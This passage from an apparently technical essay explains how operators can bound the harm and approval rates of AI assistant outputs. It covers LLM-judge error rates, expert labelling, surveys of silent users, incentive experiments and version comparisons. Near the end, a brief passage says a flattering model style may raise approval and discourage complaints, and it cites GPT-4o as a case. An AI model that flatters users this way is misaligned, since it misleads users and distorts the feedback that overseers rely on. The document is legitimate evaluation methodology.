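The judge flags 1.089% of outputs, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve is correct. The earlier correction for a judge's error rates, which starts by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, gives exactly 0.1% if the operator knows both rates. Small errors in the false-alarm rate change the result completely:

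| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.21% |
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | −0.13% |

An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the operator assumed the judge flags 80% of harmful outputs instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.11%.

Learning the false-alarm rate precisely enough takes a lot of work. If experts confirmed that 10,000 randomly chosen outputs were harmless and the judge had flagged 100 of them, the 95% range for the false-alarm rate would be 0.8% to 1.2%, the range in the table.

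Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film dataset, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero. This is a reasonable convention, but an operator who followed it in the example might wrongly conclude that the product does no harm.

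The rates in *Who's in Charge?* show how much false alarms can matter. Sharma and colleagues classified 0.076% of about 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations, or roughly 1,140, as having severe potential to distort beliefs. The sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points. But a screening model had passed 110,233 conversations to the main classifier, and if that classifier wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, about 1,100 of the 1,140 cases would be false alarms. The researchers compared the classifier with human labels on 50 conversations, too few to rule this out. They drew those 50 from conversations users had voted on, so applying the results to all traffic assumes that the classifier makes similar mistakes on conversations without votes. They caution against treating their rates as precise.

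Some harms are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of a user's condition, not harmful outputs, but they pose the same measurement problem. At that rate, more than 99% of the messages flagged by the judge in the example would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms, and that small differences in method can significantly change such estimates.

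### What the flags can still show

An operator who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can still calculate a maximum harm rate by assuming there are no false alarms and dividing the flagged share by the detection rate. In the example, the maximum is 1.21% if the judge flags at least 90% of harmful outputs, and 2.2% if it flags at least half.

The maximum harm rate can be calculated only if the detection rate has a known minimum. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows what can go wrong without one, using an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A flagged share of zero would suggest a harm rate of zero for any detection rate above zero. The check flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so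 a low quality score could not trigger a flag.

The language model that assigned those scores wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, none of which led to a failure. It also had no category for safety. When a test customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asked to confirm the order anyway, the model filed the case under "brand voice".

Changes in the harm rate are easier to measure than its level. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if a classifier has the same error rates in two samples, the false alarms cancel when one flagged share is subtracted from the other:

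change in flagged share = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × change in harm rate

Suppose the flagged share rises from 1.089% to 1.178% the next month. If the judge's error rates haven't changed and it flags a larger share of harmful outputs than harmless ones, the harm rate has risen by at least 0.089 percentage points, because the difference between those two shares can't exceed 1. With the true error rates, the harm rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the operator can't tell that it has doubled without knowing the starting rate.

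But the same rise would occur if harm stayed constant and the false-alarm rate went from 1% to 1.09%. A new model that writes in a different style could easily cause that. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden increases as suspect. They relabel the same items and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting that the rate has risen.

### What expert labels add

The most direct solution is to have experts label a random sample of all outputs, including those that nobody voted on or reported. If they labeled 10,000 outputs and the true rate was 0.1%, they would find about ten harmful ones, and the 95% range would be roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The range would be much wider if we instead took the share of outputs the judge flags and corrected it using a false-alarm rate measured on a similar number of outputs.

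The judge is more useful for choosing which outputs the experts read. Suppose the experts label a random sample of 2,000 flagged outputs and find 165 harmful ones. Allowing for sampling error, at least 0.08% of all outputs are harmful. This minimum doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge's error rates, because the experts labeled the sample themselves.

Finding the maximum rate of harm requires reading outputs that the judge didn't flag. If the experts label another 8,000 of those and find one harmful output, the harm that the judge missed could be as much as 0.07% of all outputs. The total rate of harm is then between about 0.08% and 0.17%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harm that the judge missed and the user didn't notice.

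Pinterest uses a more refined version of this approach. It samples items with many views or high risk scores more often, then weights the results to correct for this. In three policy areas, using risk scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11. A language model labels the items, and human reviewers check a random subset each day.

The labels must be extremely accurate when harm is this rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly marks just 0.1% of harmless items as violations will produce about as many false cases as real ones. They make this point about language models, but it applies equally to people. Experts may also disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI found that clinicians assessing ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether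 a response was desirable. Those were difficult cases, so disagreement across ordinary outputs would probably be much lower. Still, the expert harm rate could depend heavily on whether one or two out of three experts must object for an output to count as harmful.

Missing labels can also undo the benefits of a random sample. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that raters may decline to assess highly sensitive content, which is where harm is most likely. If experts skipped just 50 of the 10,000 sampled outputs, the worst-case upper bound would have to count all 50 as harmful. This would raise it by 0.5 percentage points, five times the true harm rate.

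Guerdan and colleagues propose a correction that combines human ratings with a language model's predictions of them. It requires either a good model of how people rate or a good model of which ratings are missing. It also assumes that ratings are missing at random given the recorded characteristics of the rater and the content, so it could fail if raters skipped outputs because of something disturbing that wasn't recorded.

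## What could an operator collect or compare to get a narrower answer?

Measuring harm takes experts, but to measure approval the operator can ask the users themselves. In the million-output example, suppose the operator picks silent users' outputs at random and asks each user whether they approved of the answer. If 40% reply and 80% of those approve, then 32% of the sample approves, 8% disapproves and 60% is still unknown. Approval among silent users is therefore between 32% and 92%. To include the voters, let U be the share of all outputs with a thumbs-up, S the silent share, a the answer rate and q the share of answers that are favourable:

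lowest approval = U + S × a × q

highest approval = lowest approval + S × (1 − a)

With U = 0.34% and S = 99.21%, the bounds are 32% and 92%, compared with 0.34% and 99.55% from votes alone. This calculation doesn't require a judge or an assumption about κ, which is displeased users' probability of voting divided by pleased users'.

The width is S × (1 − a), so it depends almost entirely on the answer rate. If only 10% replied and 80% of them approved, the bounds would be 8% and 98%. Inviting more people reduces sampling error but leaves the width alone:

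| Users invited | Answer rate | Answers that approve | Worst-case bounds | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 80% | 32% to 92% | 30% to 93% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 80% | 32% to 92% | 32% to 92% |
| 300 | 80% | 85% | 68% to 88% | 63% to 91% |

An operator who can't get 80% of a large sample to answer may manage it with a small one. After 400 of 1,000 invited users have answered, the operator could pick 100 of the other 600 at random and try much harder to reach them, with personal messages or payment. Suppose 70 of these 100 answer and 62 approve. The share of all invited users whose opinion is unknown falls from 60% to about 18%, and the bounds become 69% and 87%, or about 64% and 90% with sampling error. Statisticians call this kind of follow-up *double sampling*. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues,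 2017) combines it with worst-case bounds for randomised experiments.

The survey has to ask about the same opinion that a vote would record. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback tool with eBay users, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the text that the AI had just produced or the whole feature, so a survey should show the output it is asking about. It should also arrive soon after the output, because a week later the user may have found out, for example, that a recipe doesn't work. That later opinion may be more worth knowing, but votes don't measure it. The operator should sample outputs rather than users, because sampling users would count someone who sends one message a month as much as someone who sends a thousand.

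### Random prompts and rewards

Operators can also raise the vote rate inside the product by making the buttons more prominent or rewarding people who vote. If they do this for a random part of the traffic, true approval is the same in every group, so it must lie within every group's worst-case bounds. The overlap runs from the largest thumbs-up share in any group to 100% minus the largest thumbs-down share in any group, where each share is a percentage of all the group's outputs, including those without votes.

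Comparing groups in this way often adds little. If a reward discourages nobody from voting, it can't reduce either kind of vote. The group with the largest reward then sets both ends of the overlap, so the other groups don't narrow it further.

An experiment at Airbnb illustrates this. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed about 655,000 stays at listings that had no reviews, where the guest had not written one within about eight or nine days. Airbnb sent half of these guests its usual reminder and offered the other half a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37%. From the star ratings they report, one can work out the bounds on the share of guests who would have given five stars:

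| Group | Gave five stars | Gave fewer | No review | Bounds on five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 15.2% | 9.0% | 75.8% | 15% to 91% |
| Coupon | 21.5% | 15.6% | 63.0% | 21% to 84% |

The overlap is the coupon group's range, which is still 63 points wide even though Fradkin and Holtz guess that the programme cost about $250,000.

A Norwegian survey gave a similar result, and its answers could be checked against government records. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a random sample of adults whom the national statistics office asked about work during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Some were offered a chance to win a prepaid card worth about $110. The response rate was 45.7% without a reward and 51.6% with the better chances of winning. When all the groups were pooled, the worst-case bounds on the share of people employed before the lockdown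 were 30% and 83%. Keeping only the range shared by every group's bounds raised the lower bound to 34%. The true figure, from government records, was 57%.

Comparing groups of users narrows the bounds more when each group sees a prompt that attracts different voters. Suppose a prompt for praise gets votes from 30% of pleased users and 10% of displeased ones, while a prompt about what went wrong gets votes from 5% and 50%. If true approval is 85%, the bounds are 25.5% to 98.5% for the first prompt and 4.3% to 92.5% for the second. The overlap is 25.5% to 92.5%, which is narrower than either. Many products already use the second kind of prompt. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms almost always included a request for negative feedback, but requests for positive feedback were less common or less detailed.

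All of this assumes that a prompt or reward changes only whether people respond, not what they think or say. A question about what went wrong may remind users of faults they had overlooked, and a coupon may make them rate more generously. At Airbnb, the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 with the coupon, but Fradkin and Holtz also found that coupon reviews tended to follow worse stays than ordinary reviews with the same number of stars. If that happened because the coupon softened people's ratings, the two groups no longer had the same true average, and taking the overlap of their bounds could exclude the right answer. The Norwegian researchers could check for such effects by comparing answers about applying for unemployment benefits with government records. The two matched 98% of the time, and the match rate hardly varied with the reward. An operator can't make the same check because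 there is no official record of what users thought of an answer.

### What the extra votes reveal

Randomly assigning rewards also lets an operator test whether opinion affects who responds. If it doesn't, each group's responses should have the same average apart from sampling error. In Norway, 7.5% of respondents who weren't offered a reward had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those given the better chances of winning one. Unless the reward changed people's answers, those who respond must differ from those who don't.

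An operator could also estimate approval from only the extra votes that a prompt brings in, but this assumes that the people casting them are typical. Suppose more prominent buttons add 5 percentage points to every user's chance of voting, because they reach people who had never noticed the old ones. In the million-output example, this adds 42,500 thumbs-up and 7,500 thumbs-down votes. The extra votes are 85% positive, matching the true approval rate.

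But the extra respondents may be unusual too. In Norway, 57% of the population had been employed before the lockdown, compared with 63% of people who would respond without a reward. For those who responded only because of the reward, the estimate was 102%, with a standard error of 20 points, so they were even less typical. Offering more also made the survey's earnings error larger. Respondents' average earnings before the lockdown were 18% too high without a reward and 30% too high with the better chances of winning.

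Reminder emails changed the mix of respondents in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Chatbot users probably divide in the same way, since some ignore the thumbs and others don't notice them. A payment mainly persuades people who had declined, while a more visible button reaches those who hadn't noticed it, and neither group necessarily resembles users as a whole. An operator who varies payment and visibility separately can at least see whether the two changes bring in users with different opinions.

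Airbnb's coupon also left gaps in the reviews. In the coupon group, reviewed stays were less likely to have led to a complaint than unreviewed stays, so many of the worst experiences were still missing.

### Giving indifferent users an answer

When users with no strong opinion never vote, the lower bound on approval cannot rise above a fraction of a percent, even with a judge. A neutral button would help if some of these users clicked it. In the three-button example, 700 neutral votes per million outputs raised the lower bound to 28.2%.

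It is uncertain whether people would click a neutral button. Frik and colleagues tried a five-star scale in place of thumbs, but participants mostly preferred the thumbs, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". A single neutral button would take less effort than five stars, but an extra button can still confuse people. When the researchers added a flag beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down. A neutral button would also change what the thumbs mean, because some mildly pleased people who used to click thumbs-up would choose neutral instead. An operator should therefore introduce it for a random part of the traffic, to avoid mistaking this change for a fall in approval.

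A survey of silent users can offer a neutral answer to people who have already decided to reply. Take the same population, in which outputs please 50% of users, leave 35% indifferent and displease 15%. Suppose 40% of the surveyed users answer, and their answers are 40% pleased, 45% neutral and 15% displeased. The table compares what the operator could conclude about the share who are pleased, leaving sampling error aside:

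| Data | Range for the share who are pleased |
|---|---|
| Two buttons and a judge | 0.3% to 81.7% |
| Three buttons and a judge | 28.2% to 71.0% |
| Survey with a neutral answer | 16% to 76% |
| Survey with a neutral answer and a judge | 37% to 60% |

The last row applies the exclusion restriction to the survey, so among silent users with the same opinion, the judge's verdict must be unrelated to whether they answered it.

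### Checking the judge on a random sample

Survey answers also let the operator test the exclusion restriction between voters and silent users, which votes alone can't do. In the earlier example, users who typed thanks were more likely to vote, and their thanks also made the judge more likely to label the output good. The judge labelled 90% of thumbs-up outputs good, but only 80% of the outputs that pleased silent users. If 320 surveyed users said they approved, and they were typical of pleased silent users, the operator would see a gap of about 10 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is enough to reject the restriction. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that the restriction holds, because people who type thanks may also be the ones who answer surveys.

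Violating exclusion also affects the estimate less if the operator measures the judge's error rates from survey answers instead of votes. With the original judge, which labels 80% of approved and 30% of disapproved outputs good, both methods give 85% when exclusion holds. If the odds of not responding vary by up to a third with the judge's verdict (a sensitivity radius of 0.288), votes give a range of 72% to 98%, while a survey answered by 40% of silent users gives 78% to 92%. The survey's range is narrower because the operator has to infer the opinions of only the remaining 60%.

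If everyone in the random sample answers, the judge adds little. A thousand answers give a margin of error of ±2.2 points. Making the best possible use of the judge's verdicts on all other outputs reduces this to ±2.0, the same improvement as collecting about 190 more answers. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference would widen the margin to ±2.8 because this judge makes so many mistakes.

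Real surveys fall between these extremes, and Guerdan and colleagues designed their *doubly robust* estimator for ratings that are incomplete or come from the wrong mix of people. It adds two quantities:

- the average rating that a statistical model predicts for all outputs of interest;
- the model's average error on outputs that people did rate, weighted so that types of rater and content with few ratings count for more.

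The example of daily and occasional users shows why only the weights or the predictions have to be right. Daily users approve of 90% and occasional users of 60%, which averages to 75%. If a poor model predicted 70% for everyone, it would be 20 points too low for daily users and 10 points too high for occasional ones. Correct weights would average these errors to a 5-point correction, raising the estimate to 75%. If the model instead predicted 90% and 60% correctly, its errors would average zero within each group, so incorrect weights would not bias the estimate.

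To improve the predictions, Guerdan and colleagues prompt a language model to rate each output as a person with the rater's age, education or other traits would. Chen and colleagues advise against such personas for judges that must satisfy exclusion, but this judge doesn't have to. The doubly robust method should account for every recorded factor that affects who responds.

But the method still assumes that ratings are missing at random, so having two chances to get a model right does not help if users' opinions themselves affect whether they vote. In the million-output example, with the judge's verdict as the only recorded trait, the estimate would still be 53% rather than 85% even if the operator modeled both the ratings and the chance of a vote perfectly for each verdict.

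The assumption is safest where the operator controls which data are missing. For example, an operator might send survey invitations for conversations with bad verdicts five times as often as for the rest. The chance of an invitation then depends only on the verdict, and the method corrects for it. The operator still needs worst-case bounds or another assumption for people who ignore the invitation.

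### Is the new version better than the old one?

Sometimes the operator only has to choose between two versions of the assistant. Suppose they assign users to the versions at random. The lowest possible approval for the new version is its thumbs-up share, and the highest possible approval for the old one is 100% minus its thumbs-down share. The new version is therefore certain to be better only if:

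new version's ups + old version's downs > 100% of outputs

Without assumptions about the users who didn't vote, the new version is certain to have higher approval only if its thumbs-up and the old version's thumbs-down, each as a share of all that version's outputs, add up to more than 100%. With 3,600 ups per million for the new version and 4,500 downs per million for the old, the sum is 0.81%. Even a survey that 80% of users answered might not be enough. If 90% of those answers approved of the new version, more than 35% of the answers about the old one would have to be unfavourable for the sum to pass 100%. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues give a similar condition for ratings on any scale.

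An operator can compare two versions using a single assumption, that users with the same opinion are equally likely to vote under both. If the new version has fewer votes at every rating below some point on the scale, and more at every rating from that point up, its true average must be at least as high as the old version's. For thumbs, this means more ups and fewer downs. The operator doesn't need to know the vote probabilities, because they are the same for both versions and cancel.

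With only two opinions, the assumption gives the size of both approval rates as well. Let the old version get 3,400 ups and 4,500 downs per million outputs, and the new one 3,600 and 3,000. The ratio of ups equals the ratio of approval rates, and the ratio of downs equals the ratio of disapproval rates:

new approval / old approval = 3,600 / 3,400 = 1.059

new disapproval / old disapproval = 3,000 / 4,500 = 0.667

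The only pair of rates that satisfies both equations is 85% for the old version and 90% for the new. Here the version serves as the shadow variable, in place of the judge's verdict. Assuming a constant κ would give only the direction of the change. Assuming that each of the two vote probabilities is constant is stronger, so it also gives the rates themselves.

The approval levels are much less certain than the direction of the change, though. With a million outputs for each version, sampling error alone is about ±11 points for the old version's approval and ±7 for the new one's, because the calculation relies on the small difference between 3,400 and 3,600 thumbs-up votes. The direction is clear because thumbs-down votes fell by a third, which is far too much to be chance.

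### When a new version changes who votes

The two versions might also differ in how readily people vote. If approval were 85% under both, the same counts would appear if the new version made pleased users 6% more likely to vote and displeased users a third less likely. Approval could even have fallen to 80%, if displeased users had become half as likely to vote and pleased users 12.5% more likely. A warmer or more flattering style could plausibly have both effects, by encouraging thanks and making complaints feel rude. (Flattery may also raise approval itself, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o. That would not violate the assumption, although the higher approval might not be a good thing.)

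The conclusion that the new version is better would be wrong only if pleased users were at least 6% more likely to vote under the new version and displeased users were also at least a third less likely to. The estimated approval levels are more sensitive to changes in voting rates. The old version's approval would be 92%, not 85%, if pleased users were just 3% more likely to vote under the new version, and 78% if they were 3% less likely.

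Changes in how strongly users feel can mislead the operator even when each user's readiness to vote at a given strength of feeling stays the same. In the example with four opinions and two buttons, delighted users voted ten times as often as content ones, and furious users ten times as often as annoyed ones. Suppose a friendlier version turns 50,000 content users into delighted ones and 10,000 furious users into annoyed ones. The same users approve as before, so approval stays at 85%. But ups rise from 2,650 to 3,100 and downs fall from 3,000 to 2,550, so the approval estimate from the two equations rises from 47% to 55%. Users do feel better about the new version, but both estimates are far below the true approval rate.

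If thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes both rise well beyond chance from one version to the other, a change in approval alone can't explain it, and the vote probabilities must have changed. Larger vote buttons would have this effect, so the operator should keep the interface the same for both versions. Comparing versions in different months is also riskier than assigning users at random, because voting habits may change over time.

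Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, even if every user's voting habits stay the same. Occasional users may vote less often than daily ones, whatever their opinion. If the new version mainly pleases more occasional users, a smaller share of pleased users will vote. The operator can avoid this error by solving the equations separately for each group.

An operator can use a judge to compare versions whose users vote at different rates. Chen and colleagues treat each version as a separate problem, with its own vote probabilities and equations for the judge's verdicts, and then find the largest and smallest possible difference in approval. Suppose approval was 85% under both versions and only the readiness to vote changed. If the exclusion restriction held within each version, the original judge would label 72.6% of silent users' outputs good under the new version, and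 the equations would give 85% for both. The comparison would still work if the judge were more lenient towards the new version's style, because the votes on that version would reveal the judge's error rates there.
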